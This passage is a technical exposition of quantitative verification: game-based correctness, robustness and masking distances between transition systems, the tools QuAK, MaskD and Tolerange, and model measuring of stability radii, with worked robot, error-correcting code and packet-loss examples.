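It treats the number of labels as a constant. If both systems have the same number of states and two transitions per state, and a computer performs a billion operations per second, the bound gives these times, ignoring the constant factor:

| States in each system | Operations | Time |
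|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 44 minutes |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 127 million years |

The time grows with the eighth power of the number of states, so the guarantee stops being practical somewhere between 30 and 100 states. Most of that time comes from the number of repetitions, since a single pass over the game for two 1,000-state systems involves about four million moves and takes milliseconds. The guarantee can also require far more moves than needed. For I4 and S1 it requires 110,592, while the hand calculation took 14 moves, or 7 rounds. An engineer with large systems would therefore run value iteration with the early stopping test, or use policy iteration, which Fahrenberg and colleagues refer to for mean-payoff games. Policy iteration fixes a strategy for one player, computes the other player's best response, and improves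 the strategy until it can't be improved further.

Discounted distances are easier to approximate because moves after the first k have weight at most λᵏ. For a fixed λ, Černý and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Translating other distances into games

These algorithms can't yet solve the general game of Fahrenberg and Legay, because its players build two separate paths, whereas a solver needs a single path with a weight on each move. Fahrenberg and colleagues close this gap with the product construction. Player 2's positions store the label a that Player 1 has just used, and her reply with a label b gets a weight f(a, b). The translation works for any trace distance that we can calculate from the sequence 0, f(a₀, b₀), 0, f(a₁, b₁), …, where the zeros are Player 1's moves. The usual distances all qualify:

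| Trace distance | Weight f(a, b) | Value of the play | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact match | 0 if a = b, otherwise infinite | sum | polynomial |
| point-wise | d(a, b) | largest weight | polynomial |
| Cantor | 0 if a = b, otherwise 1 | depends on how early the first 1 appears | polynomial |
| discounted sum | d(a, b)/√λ | sum, discounted by √λ per move | NP ∩ co-NP |
| limit average | 2 · d(a, b) | average per move | NP ∩ co-NP |
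| maximum lead | a − b | largest absolute running total | nondeterministic exponential time |

The factor 2 serves the same purpose as the weight 2 used by Černý and colleagues, and √λ appears because each round has two moves. The paper multiplies d(a, b) by √λ instead of dividing by it, so every discounted distance is too small by a factor of λ.

The first three distances need no averaging. For the point-wise distance, a program takes each weight w that occurs in the game and marks the positions from which Player 1 can force a reply of weight at least w. The distance is the largest w for which the initial position is marked. The paper's rule for extending the marks backwards is too strict, because it requires every reply to lead to a marked position. Taken literally, it would find that S1 simulates I4. When I4 plays b from (1, 1), the legal reply leads to (2, 2), where Player 2 loses, but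 a mislabelled reply leads to the unmarked position (2, 0), so neither (1, 1) nor the initial position is ever marked. The rule should mark a position if every reply either has weight at least w or leads to a marked position.

The maximum lead is the hardest case because a position of the game doesn't record how far one trace is ahead of the other. The algorithm guesses a bound and checks whether Player 1 can push the running total beyond it. In its general form, this check takes exponential time. Fahrenberg and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists.

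For bisimulation, Player 2's positions also record which system Player 1 just moved in, so there are up to twice as many positions. Similar changes work for the other branching distances, where Player 1 sees Player 2's replies as he plays. They don't work for trace inclusion, because Player 1 must choose his whole run in advance.

### Adding liveness

The specifications so far only exclude bad steps. Černý and colleagues also consider two kinds of liveness condition. A Büchi condition is a set of states that a run must visit infinitely often. A Streett condition is a list of pairs of sets, and a run that visits the first set of a pair infinitely often must also visit the second infinitely often. For example, a system that keeps receiving requests must keep granting them. If Player 1's run satisfies the implementation's condition and Player 2's run violates the specification's, the play gets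 the highest possible value, 1. Otherwise its value is the limit average, as before. They don't combine liveness with discounting. A discounted value depends mainly on the beginning of a run, while liveness depends only on what happens in the long run.

With Büchi conditions, the distance can still be computed in polynomial time, within the same bound as before. The solver only has to distinguish three cases: Player 2 visits her required states infinitely often, only Player 1 visits his infinitely often, or neither does. With a Streett condition, the solver must track the order in which the play last visited the various states. The best algorithm Černý and colleagues give for this case takes time 2^O(n log n), where n = |S||S′|. For two systems of ten states each, n is 100 and n log₂ n is about 664, so a running time near the bound would be impractical even for systems this small.

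Liveness also affects the strategies. In the previous section's example of two routes with error rates of 1/2 and 1, a Player 2 who takes the second route once in every m turns gets an average of

((m − 1) · 1/2 + 1) / m = 1/2 + 1/(2m).

This is 0.55 for m = 10 and 0.505 for m = 100. Any matching that a program can print as a finite table is therefore slightly worse than the distance of 1/2. She reaches that distance only by waiting longer each time.

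The same kind of strategy can hide a liveness violation completely. Suppose S1 also requires state 1 to occur infinitely often, so the robot has to keep moving. I1 violates this because it only checks its battery. But Player 2 can mislabel the transition from 0 to 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and answer correctly in all other rounds. Her run satisfies the condition and her average tends to 0, so by the definitions I1 has a correctness distance of 0. Liveness should therefore be checked separately, with a yes-or-no method, when using the limit average.

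### Bounds from smaller systems

When the product game is too large, merging states can still give a lower and an upper bound on the distance. Černý and colleagues define two ways to do this. In the existential abstraction, one group of states has a transition to another if at least one state of the first has a transition to at least one state of the second. In the universal abstraction, every state of the first group must have a transition to every state of the second. If we write these as ∃ and ∀, the correctness distance satisfies

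d(I∀, S∃) ≤ d(I, S) ≤ d(I∃, S∀).

The existential abstraction of the specification gives Player 2 extra moves, which can only lower the value, and the universal abstraction removes some of her moves, which can only raise it. Abstracting the implementation has the opposite effects, because Player 1 gains or loses the moves.

Here is what happens if we leave I4 unchanged and merge states of S1:

| Merged states of S1 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
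|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |

If we merge states 1 and 2, the transition from 1 to 2 becomes a loop labeled b, so the existential abstraction permits any number of moves in a row and the lower bound is 0. In the universal abstraction, the transition from 0 to the merged state disappears because state 0 has a transition to 1 but not to 2. Only the a-loop at state 0 remains reachable, so Player 2 makes an error on each b. If we merge all three states, the universal abstraction has no transitions left and the upper bound is 1, a bound that holds for any pair of systems.

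The universal condition is stricter than necessary. An upper bound is still valid if every state of the first group has a transition to some state of the second, since Player 2 can always copy such a move in the original specification. Under this weaker condition, the transition from 0 to the merged state of 1 and 2 remains, and the merged specification allows one move between checks. I4 then forces one error in four rounds, so the upper bound is again 1/4, while the lower bound stays at 0.

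Merging states of the implementation can also produce a false lower bound. If a state of the universal abstraction loses all its transitions, the game as defined goes to the error state and gives a lower bound of 1, even if the true distance is smaller. Černý and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every state of a transition system to have an outgoing transition, so a program has to reject such an abstraction.

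Even wide intervals can be enough to compare two designs. If the upper bound for one design is below the lower bound for another, the first design is closer to the specification. If the intervals overlap, the engineer has to split some of the groups and compute the bounds again. By the running-time bound above, reducing two 1,000-state systems to 30 groups each cuts the worst-case time to compute each bound from millions of years to under an hour, if the groups still have about two transitions each.

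### Software

The most active tool in this area is the Quantitative Automata Kit, or QuAK, an open-source C++ program from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and its partners. It analyses single automata with weighted transitions, where the value of a word is the highest value of any run on it. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool computes the highest value an automaton can reach and checks whether one automaton's values never exceed another's. QuAK supports maxima, minima and limit averages, but not discounted sums. For the highest value and for each failed comparison, the 2025 version also returns a witness, which is a word made of an initial part followed by a repeated loop.

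QuAK has no function for simulation distances, because its automata don't have two opposing players. It can still help when only one player has choices. For an implementation with a single run, such as I4, an engineer can enter the product as an automaton, giving each round with an error the weight −1 and every transition the same letter. The highest value is then −1/4, so the distance is 1/4. Alternatively, she can fix a matching strategy for Player 2 and give errors the weight 1, which makes the highest value an upper bound on the distance. Chalupa and colleagues don't mention either use in their description of QuAK, but both follow from the definitions.

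Computing a trace-inclusion distance requires comparing values over all traces, which is undecidable in general for limit averages. Chalupa and colleagues list the comparison as polynomial when both automata are deterministic. S1 is deterministic, but adding the wrong labels makes it nondeterministic, because state 0 then has two transitions for b, one correct and one mislabelled. The polynomial case therefore doesn't apply here.

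Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues presented *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* at the Computer Aided Verification conference in July 2026. In a nested automaton, a parent automaton starts a child automaton at certain events, and the child returns a number when it finishes. If a child starts at each request and counts the steps until the next grant, the parent can measure the average response time. An ordinary weighted automaton can't express this average because a response time can be arbitrarily long. The extended QuAK tool answers threshold questions, such as whether some behaviour has an average response time of at least 5.

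In their benchmarks, Henzinger and colleagues limit both the number of waiting requests and the response time, and allow each run 300 seconds and 30 GB of memory. QuAK answered a question about the worst response time in 71 seconds with 128 waiting requests and a limit of 256 steps. It took 284 seconds to answer one about the average with 7 requests and a limit of 10 steps, and ran out of memory with 8 requests. The average is harder because QuAK has to track the exact result of every active child, whereas for the worst case it can track just one.

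MaskD is closer to the simulation distances, because it solves a game between a specification and an implementation. Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018), and Putruele, Demasi and colleagues describe it in a tool paper, *MaskD* (2022). The user supplies a fault-free model and a version with explicit faults. The tool returns 1/(1 + f), where f is the smallest number of faults that can lead to a visible failure, or 0 if no number of faults can. The time to solve the game is linear in its size, but the game grows quickly. For a memory cell that stores each bit in several copies, Castro and colleagues report 0.7 seconds with three copies, 27 seconds with seven and more than 34 minutes with nine. *Tolerange Tool* (2024) extends the approach to systems with probabilities. It returns the expected number of user-defined milestones, such as delivered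 packets, that the system still reaches when faults occur.

None of these programs takes a system and a specification and returns the correctness or coverage distance. An engineer who needs one of these distances has to write the product construction herself and either program the value iteration or pass the game to a general solver for mean-payoff games.

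## Measuring how many faults a correct system absorbs

The robots I1 and I2 both satisfy S1, so their correctness distance to it is 0. The coverage distance separates them only by the behaviour they lack. An engineer may also want to know what happens when a correct robot malfunctions, for example when a loose contact makes it move although its program selected a battery check. The robustness distance measures how often such errors would be harmful. The masking distance counts how many faults must occur before a user can notice a difference.

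### The robustness game

For the robustness distance, Černý and colleagues use an "error modification", which lets the implementation put wrong labels on its transitions, but only with Player 2's permission. A round has three steps:

1. Player 2 decides whether the implementation may make an error in this round.
2. Player 1 takes a transition of the implementation. If Player 2 has allowed errors, he may give it a wrong label.
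3. Player 2 answers with a transition of the specification that has the label Player 1 used. She can't mislabel anything herself.

A round scores 1 if Player 2 forbids errors and 0 if she allows them. (In the formal game a round has four moves, because both systems record her decision, and each record of a ban has weight 2.) If she has no answer in step 3, the play enters the error state and the value is 1. With the limit average, the robustness distance is therefore the share of rounds in which she has to forbid errors, and a lower value means a more robust system. An engineer can't simply forbid real faults, so in those rounds they have to be prevented by other means, such as shielding or a second sensor. The stability radius, a measure from a different approach called model measuring, can express the same quantity.

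I1 has a single a-loop, and its only possible error is to move instead of checking its battery. Player 2 can allow errors in two rounds. If Player 1 uses both, S1 is in state 2, where a third b would break the rule, so Player 2 forbids errors in the third round. I1 then checks its battery and S1 returns to state 0. Player 2 can't forbid errors less often, because Player 1 could play bbb in any three consecutive rounds that all allow errors, so the distance is 1/3.

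I2 may move once between checks, so it tolerates fewer errors. Suppose Player 2 allows an error in the first round and Player 1 uses it to put the label b on the a-loop. I2 is still in state 0, but S1 is in state 1. I2 can legally move once more, which takes S1 to state 2. Player 2 has to forbid errors in that round and the next, so the distance is 2/3.

| Implementation | Coverage distance from S1 | Robustness distance from S1 |
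|---|---|---|
| I1 (only checks) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| I2 (at most one move between checks) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S1 itself | 0 | 1 |

The two distances add up to 1 for these three robots, but not in general. If a specification permits every sequence of labels, an implementation identical to it has distance 0 on both measures.

### Two oddities

S1 has distance 1 from itself because Player 2 has to forbid errors in every round. If she allows an error in state 0, Player 1 puts the label b on the a-loop, and the implementation can then make two more legal moves, which gives three b's in a row. Errors in the other states are just as critical. Černý and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a system whose distance from itself is any given fraction between 0 and 1. For example, a system that repeats two fixed labels followed by a free choice between a and b has distance 2/3 from itself, because only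 the third step tolerates a wrong label.

This makes sense for a measure of safety margin. A robot that already uses everything S1 permits has no margin, and a score of 0 would wrongly suggest that it could absorb any number of errors. But it means the robustness distance isn't a directed metric, although it satisfies the triangle inequality. That inequality is less useful here than it was for the correctness distance, because the definitions give a simpler and stronger rule. If a specification C simulates a specification B, every implementation is at least as close to C as to B. For example, I1 has distance 1/2 from I2 when I2 serves as the specification, and only 1/3 from the looser S1. If C doesn't simulate B, the distance from B to C is 1 and the triangle inequality holds trivially.

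The other oddity is that every incorrect implementation scores 1, because Player 1 can break the specification without making an error and Player 2's bans don't help. I3, I4 and I5 all score 1. So does the robot that can break the rule once at the start and then obeys it forever, even though its correctness distance under the limit average is 0. A robustness distance of 1 can therefore mean either a faulty design or a correct design with no margin, and an engineer has to run the ordinary simulation check first to tell which.

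### A test on error-correcting codes

Černý and colleagues tested the robustness distance on three ways of sending data over a noisy channel whose only errors are flipped bits. The first has no error correction. The second is the Hamming(7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits so the receiver can correct one flipped bit in each block of seven. The third, triple modular redundancy, sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote. The specification is an ideal system that tolerates any number of flips.

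| Method | Bits sent per data bit | Tolerated errors | Robustness distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 1 | none | 1 |
| Hamming(7,4) | 1.75 | 1 in 7 bits | 6/7 |
| triple redundancy | 3 | 1 in 3 bits | 2/3 |

Each distance equals 1 − e, where e is the tolerated error rate. This follows from the game, in which Player 2 can allow errors in each Hamming block until one occurs. Her worst case is a flip in the first bit, after which she has to forbid errors in the other six bits.

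The test shows that the distance recovers tolerances already known from the design of the codes. A Hamming code can still fail on a channel that flips no more than one bit in seven on average. If the channel flips only one bit in 14, but always two in the same block, the code can't correct them. The distance also doesn't include the overhead of the redundancy, which the second column shows.

### Counting faults until someone notices

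The masking distance from *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* is the number that MaskD computes from a fault-free model and a version with explicit faults. A system masks a fault if the fault has no consequence that a user can observe. Castro and colleagues represent each fault as a separate transition, such as "bit 2 flips". They call the players the refuter and the verifier, and these correspond to Player 1 and Player 2:

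1. Player 1 takes a transition in either of the two models.
2. If it is an ordinary transition, Player 2 must answer with the same label in the other model. If it is a fault, she plays a special masking move, and the fault-free model stays in its current state.

Player 1 wants to reach the error state after as few faults as possible. The payoff of a play is

lim (as n → ∞) of eₙ / (1 + Fₙ),

where eₙ is 1 if the n-th move leads into the error state or stays there, and 0 otherwise, and Fₙ is the number of faults so far. A play that never reaches the error state has payoff 0, and one that reaches it after f faults has payoff 1/(1 + f).

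For example, a memory cell can store a 0 in three copies and read them by majority vote. Player 1 flips one copy and then a second, and Player 2 masks each fault. Player 1 then reads the cell, which returns 1, while the fault-free model can only return 0. This difference appears after two faults, so the distance is 1/3. The evaluation in the 2018 paper describes this cell as able to mask two faults, but the formula also counts the fault that leads to the failure, so the cell masks only one.

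Castro and colleagues computed the distance for five kinds of system. The fault counts in this table follow from their distances by the formula:

| System | Fault | Size | Faults until a visible difference | Masking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cell | a bit flips | 3, 5, 7, 9 bits | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 |
| Modular redundancy with a perfect voter | a module gives a wrong output | 3, 5, 7, 9 modules | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 |
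| Dining philosophers | one picks up the forks in the wrong order | 2, 3, 4, 5 philosophers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 |
| Byzantine generals | a loyal officer turns traitor | 3, 4 generals | 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/3 |
| Bounded retransmission protocol | a message gets lost | 1, 3, 5, 7 retransmissions | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 |

The results agree with what we know about these systems. Neighbouring philosophers share a fork, and they can't deadlock as long as one philosopher picks up the forks in a different order from the rest. All n − 1 of the others have to change their order before they can deadlock. In the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals must agree on a plan although traitors send false messages, and it takes at least four generals to cope with one traitor. The file-transfer protocol fails when the first transmission and every retransmission of the same piece of a file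 get lost, so the distances were the same for files of one, three and five pieces.

For the protocol, Castro and colleagues used a "weak" version of the distance, which ignores internal steps that a user can't see. Without the weak version, Player 1 could win by choosing a retransmission, which the fault-free model doesn't make.

In MaskD, the engineer writes each process as a list of actions with conditions and marks some actions as faulty or internal. Besides the distance, MaskD can print the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. The largest instances took 115 minutes for nine modules and about 14 minutes for five philosophers.

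The masking distance also satisfies a triangle inequality if each version of a system includes the previous version's faults. Suppose a first version has distance 1/10 from the fault-free model, and a second version, with more kinds of fault, has distance 1/10 from the first. The second version is then at most 1/5 from the fault-free model, so it takes at least four faults to expose a difference between them. This bound is safe but loose, since a distance of 1/10 means that it takes at least nine faults to expose a difference in each of the two original comparisons.

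### Which of the two to use

Triple redundancy has a robustness distance of 2/3 and a masking distance of 1/3. The values differ because the robustness distance is based on a rate and the masking distance on a total. In the robustness game, each new block of three bits can absorb another error, indefinitely. In the masking game, Player 1 chooses when the faults occur, so he flips two copies before anything can repair the first.

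Castro and colleagues criticise the robustness distance because a designer can improve it by removing critical behaviour from a system, as happens with the robots. Removing the second move from S1 gives I2 and lowers the distance from 1 to 2/3. Removing the first move as well gives I1 and lowers the distance to 1/3, though I1 is useless as a robot. The coverage distance rises by the same amount each time, so an engineer can detect the removal by checking both distances. Triple redundancy also improves the score, but without removing behaviour.

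They also object that each error is only a copy of an existing transition with a different label. Such errors suit flipped bits in a transmission, but not a philosopher who changes his habits or a memory cell whose damage shows only when it is read. The objection applies more to the published distance than to its framework, which lets an engineer add other transitions to the error model.

They also point out that the robustness distance applies only to correct implementations and that a system can have a positive distance from itself. But the masking distance has a stricter requirement. It is 1 unless the faulty version, with its faults switched off, is bisimilar to the fault-free model. I2 would score 1 against S1, since Player 1 can make two moves in S1 that I2 can't match. A fault-free model does have masking distance 0 from itself, but only because nobody has added any faults to it. A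 low masking distance accounts only for the faults someone has included in the model. Castro and colleagues recommend using the measures together.

### Faults with probabilities

The masking distance treats a fault that happens once a century like one that happens every second. *A Stochastic Game Approach to Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) adds probabilities, so that a transition leads to a probability distribution over states. When Player 2 matches a transition, she also chooses a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the random outcomes in one model with those in the other. For example, if both models refresh their memory with probability p, she pairs a refresh in one with a refresh in the other. There can be infinitely many couplings, but systems of linear equations describe them all, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the implementation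 masks every fault.

Most systems fail eventually, so the 2022 paper replaces the distance with the expected number of milestones, such as clock ticks, before the failure. Tolerange computes this number, and higher values are now better. Player 2 maximizes it and Player 1 minimizes it, but Player 1 has to play fairly, which means he can't forever ignore an option that keeps being available. Otherwise he could read the memory cell forever, so the clock would never tick and the cell would score 0 without ever failing.

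In the main experiment, each tick triggers a refresh with probability p, which restores all copies to the majority value, and makes a bit flip possible with probability q. The expected numbers of ticks before a failure for q = 0.05 are, rounded:

| Copies | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 240 |
| 5 | 140 | 260 | 2,660 |
| 7 | 300 | 800 | 29,280 |

We can derive these values. If n flips are enough to outvote the correct copies, the cell fails after n flips with no refresh in between. Player 1 uses every chance to flip a bit, so the expected number of ticks is

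((1 + p/q)ⁿ − 1) / p.

For three copies, n is 2, and p = q = 0.05 gives (2² − 1)/0.05 = 60. Apart from rounding and small numerical errors, the formula reproduces 26 of the 27 published tick counts. The other is published as 4.44 but should be 4.4.

The masking distance always ranks five copies above three, but the probabilities can reverse that ranking. Three copies with frequent refreshing (p = 0.5) last 240 ticks, while five with rare refreshing (p = 0.05) last only 140. Castro and colleagues point out that a designer might choose the cheaper hardware and accept more work for the software. The number of ticks also depends heavily on q, which is often hard to estimate. At p = 0.5, seven copies last about 29,280 ticks if q is 0.05 but only 2,590 if q is 0.1, which is slightly less than five copies last when q is 0.05.

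In another experiment, each processor writes to memory through its own voter. With nine such pairs, the system lasts 75 ticks if processors and voters each fail with probability 0.05, but 56 ticks if one kind of component fails with probability 0.09 and the other with 0.01, regardless of which is more reliable. So when the two probabilities have the same sum, spreading the risk evenly is better than pairing a very reliable voter with a poor processor.

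The 2022 results cover only strategies that depend on the current position alone. In *Quantifying Masking Fault-Tolerance via Fair Stochastic Games*, Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2023) extended these results to strategies with memory and let milestones have different weights. They proved that the value is still well defined if a finite version of the game, in which Player 2 uses only the extreme couplings, ends in failure with probability 1 whenever Player 1 plays fairly. An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time.

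If the milestone is a tick of the clock, the value resembles the mean time to failure that reliability engineers use. Engineers normally have to list the failure states by hand, whereas the game finds them by comparing the two models. Undiscounted bisimulation metrics for probabilistic systems also compare two models, but their value is 1 for every system that is certain to fail eventually, so they cannot distinguish between such systems. Castro and colleagues had no probabilistic version of the weak masking distance in 2023, so the fault-free model still has to match every internal step of a recovery procedure.

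## Measuring how far a model can change before it violates its specification

The robustness and masking distances each use a game with a built-in way of counting faults. In model measuring, the engineer supplies the way of counting, and an algorithm computes how far a model can change before it violates its specification. *From Model Checking to Model Measuring* (Henzinger and Otop, 2013) starts with the example of the handshake that opens an internet connection. The client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with SYN-ACK, and the client responds with ACK. A verifier can prove that the handshake terminates if the channel delivers every packet. An engineer could add particular faults to the model, such as the loss of the first reply, but she can't be sure that she has listed them all. She could instead assume only that infinitely many packets get through whenever the parties send infinitely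 many, but this may be too weak to prove termination. It would be more useful to know how many losses the handshake can survive.

### The stability radius

The method needs a similarity measure, a function d_M that gives the distance of any changed model M′ from a fixed model M. The distance must be 0 for M itself and never negative. Henzinger and Otop assign each trace a number, such as the number of packets lost along it, and define d_M(M′) as the supremum of these numbers over the traces of M′. Two models with the same traces therefore have the same distance from M, even if their structures differ.

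If M satisfies the specification P, the stability radius is

r = sup {ρ ≥ 0 : every M′ with d_M(M′) < ρ satisfies P}.

Henzinger and Otop then scale the radius r to the "model measure" [P] = 1 − 2^(−r−1). Radii of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16, and an infinite radius gives 1.

The correctness distance counts how often the specification's rules must be broken to match a given implementation. Model measuring keeps the specification fixed and changes the model, so correct systems can get different values. Suppose we measure changes to a robot's trace by counting wrong labels. I1, which only checks its battery, has radius 3 with respect to S1, because it takes three wrong labels to turn its trace into one with three moves in a row. I2 has radius 1, because one wrong label turns move, check, move into three moves. S1 also has radius 1.

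If every trace of M violates P, the radius r is the distance from M within which all models still violate P, and the measure is 2^(−r−1), which is at most 1/2. I4, for example, repeats three moves and one check, and one change in every four steps makes its trace legal. If distance is the average number of wrong labels per step rather than their total, the radius is 1/4, the same as I4's correctness distance, and the measure is about 0.42.

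A model with both permitted and forbidden traces always has radius 0 and measure 1/2, so the measure is a poor way to grade partly faulty systems. For example, a robot that is free to move or check at every step has measure 1/2, which is better than I4's 0.42, even though its correctness distance of 1/3 is worse than I4's 1/4.

If M satisfies both P and Q, the measure of "P and Q" is the smaller of their separate measures, so an engineer can measure requirements one at a time. Henzinger and Otop state this rule without the restriction, but it fails for specifications that M violates. For example, if M always starts with the label a, then "starts with b" and "starts with c" can each have a positive measure, but their conjunction has measure 0 because no system satisfies it.

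### Finding the cheapest violation

An ordinary model checker can build one automaton that accepts the traces of M and another that accepts the traces that violate P. It then combines them into a product and looks for a trace that both accept. Model measuring adapts this procedure in three steps:

1. A weighted automaton replaces the automaton for M. It accepts deviating traces as well and assigns each a price, which is 0 for the traces of M.
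2. The program forms the product with the automaton for violations and keeps the weights.
3. Instead of checking whether the product accepts anything, the program computes the lowest price of an accepted run.

The radius equals c, the infimum of the values of the traces that violate P. If M′ is at a distance below c, each of its traces has a value below c. Every violating trace has a value of at least c, so M′ has none and satisfies P. The radius is therefore at least c. For any ρ above c, some violating trace has a value below ρ. A system with only this trace is at a distance below ρ and violates P, so the radius is at most c.

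The search is easier than computing a correctness distance because a single player chooses both the deviations and the trace, with no opponent. When weights are summed, the search reduces to finding a shortest path in a graph, which takes O(n log n) time for a product of size n. The same bound holds when the maximum weight is used instead of the sum. Discounted sums and limit averages also take polynomial time.

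These bounds refer to the size of the automata. Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs. The automaton for the violations of an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula.

### A protocol that fails at the third loss

Suppose a specification requires every message to arrive. The sender transmits each message as five packets, one per step, and the receiver can reconstruct the message from any three of them. The system then meets the specification as long as no message loses more than two packets.

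In the model M, the channel delivers every packet. We label a delivered packet d and a lost one l. The weighted automaton needs a single state, with a d-loop of weight 0 and an l-loop of weight 1. The automaton for violations counts the packets sent and the packets lost in the current message. This takes 12 states, plus a failure state that it enters at the third loss within a message.

The accepted run with the lowest value loses three packets of one message and delivers everything else. Its value is 3, so the radius is 3 and the measure is 1 − 2⁻⁴ = 15/16. Henzinger and Otop describe the radius in their prose as the maximal number of lost packets that the system tolerates, which would be 2 and would give 7/8. But their definition uses a strict inequality, so the radius is the smallest value at which a violation appears, and every model at a distance below 3 is correct. When the values are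 whole numbers, the number of tolerated faults is the radius minus 1.

To get a tolerated loss rate, we replace the sum with the limit average. If every message must arrive, the radius is then 0, because a channel that ruins one message and then works perfectly has a long-run loss rate of 0. We therefore weaken the specification to require only that infinitely many messages arrive. To violate this, the channel must eventually lose at least three packets of every message, so the radius is 3/5. At any lower loss rate, infinitely many messages lose at most two packets and arrive.

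The same calculation for all four rules gives these radii, with the measures in brackets:

| Rule for adding up losses | Every message arrives | Messages keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 3 (15/16) | infinite (1) |
| limit average | 0 (1/2) | 3/5 (0.67) |
| maximum | 1 (3/4) | 1 (3/4) |
| discounted sum | 0 (1/2) | 0 (1/2) |

The maximum is the same whether the channel loses one packet or many. The discounted sum is 0 in both columns because the channel can work perfectly for a long time and start losing packets only when each loss adds almost nothing to the sum. Discounting makes more sense for a protocol that finishes after a few steps, such as the handshake, because the faults that could break it must occur early.

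### Adding faults without rewriting the model

The sender in this example never reacts to a loss, so one state is enough to assign weights to the deviations. A sender that retransmits after a timeout is harder to handle, because a loss takes it into states that the fault-free model never reaches, and its behavior there may look nothing like a normal trace with a few wrong labels. A separate automaton for assigning weights would have to reproduce the whole protocol, and editing the protocol's model by hand is error-prone.

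Henzinger and Otop's solution is a "hypervisor", a second automaton that runs alongside the model. Each hypervisor state determines which transitions the model may take at that step and the weight of each. In its idle state, the hypervisor leaves the model's transitions unchanged and adds no weight, so every normal trace still has weight 0.

Modeling lost packets takes only one more hypervisor state, called "loss". Suppose the two parties communicate through a shared variable. In the loss state, the model takes a normal transition, but the shared variable then reverts to its old value. The sender moves on as if it had sent the packet, while the receiver gets nothing new. Each step in this state has weight 1. The hypervisor and the model together form a weighted automaton, which goes into the product as before. The protocol's own transitions determine what it does after a loss, so the engineer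 doesn't have to know this.

Henzinger and Otop interpret the limit average in this construction as the tolerated ratio of lost packets. Strictly, it is the average number of losses per step rather than per packet sent. If a protocol sends a packet only every tenth step, a channel that loses every packet has a value of 1/10.

Other hypervisors delete, insert, substitute or swap labels. An engineer can apply them one after another to obtain an edit distance between traces, and can always merge the sequence into a single hypervisor. A hypervisor can also represent an intruder who intercepts and forges packets. A protocol can rarely withstand unlimited forgery, but the radius measures how many forged packets it takes to break it. For specifications about branching behaviour, a hypervisor can duplicate or remove branches. This covers mutations, the small changes engineers make to a circuit to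 test how thoroughly a specification checks it.

Any similarity measure that a weighted automaton can compute also has a hypervisor, though in the worst case the hypervisor computes the measure without using the model. Henzinger and Otop also state that the robustness distance equals one minus the model measure for a suitable similarity measure. This can hold only after a change of scale, because the model measure is never below 1/2 when the specification is satisfied, and the correct robot I2 has a robustness distance of 2/3, which would give a model measure of 1/3.

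### Where the computation becomes hard

Computation tree logic (CTL) can express properties that depend on choices, for example that the system can return to its initial state from every reachable state. A single trace can't violate such a property, so Henzinger and Otop's algorithm for the model measure has to work with trees of possible behaviour. It takes exponential time, while an ordinary CTL check takes time linear in the length of the formula.

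They show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. Suppose the similarity measure gives a finite distance to every model of a certain kind. Then the measure of a formula is 1 only if no model of this kind violates it. Computing the measure therefore settles whether the negated formula is satisfiable, a problem that is complete for exponential time.

Reordering causes a more serious problem, because it can make the measure impossible to compute. Suppose certain pairs of neighbouring labels may be swapped any number of times, and the distance of a trace from M is the smallest number of swaps that turns it into a trace of M. A program can compute this distance for a given trace in polynomial time. Yet Henzinger and Otop prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an LTL formula has measure 1 under this similarity measure. A finite automaton can't compute the distance, because a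 label may move past arbitrarily many others and the automaton would have to store all of them. An engineer who studies packets that arrive out of order should therefore limit how far a packet can fall behind, so that a finite memory is enough.

### Prices per message, continuous systems and repair

When the distance is the sum of penalties over the system's whole lifetime, the five-packet protocol has radius 3. But the protocol still meets its specification if the channel loses two packets of every message forever, even though that channel is at infinite distance from the perfect one. The radius doesn't reflect this tolerance because the penalties add up across messages.

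The nested automata that QuAK analyses offer a better way to measure change. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2018) show in *Nested Weighted Automata* that nested automata can express model measuring. The parent automaton can start a child at the beginning of each message, the child counts the losses until the message ends, and the parent takes the highest count. The radius is still 3, but it now means three losses within one message. An ordinary automaton could do this for five-packet messages by counting in its states, but a nested one also works if messages have no maximum length. Nested automata also solve the problem of idle steps. If the parent starts a child only when the sender transmits a packet, its average ignores all other steps and gives the loss rate per packet.

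These values are harder to compute. When the parent averages sums of non-negative weights, the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues may need exponential memory. It takes polynomial time if the total size of the child automata has a fixed limit, as it does for a simple loss counter. If the children may also add negative weights and the parent takes the highest result, the problem becomes undecidable.

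*Model measuring for hybrid systems* (Henzinger and Otop, 2014) extends the method to systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a thermostat that switches a heater while the temperature drifts. It expresses distances with monotonic hybrid automata, in which increasing the parameter can only add behaviours. For example, if the parameter is the temperature sensor's maximum error, every behaviour possible with a maximum of half a degree is also possible with a maximum of one degree. A violation that appears at one value therefore remains at all higher values, and the radius marks where violations begin. The paper also gives conditions under which an algorithm can solve the problem.

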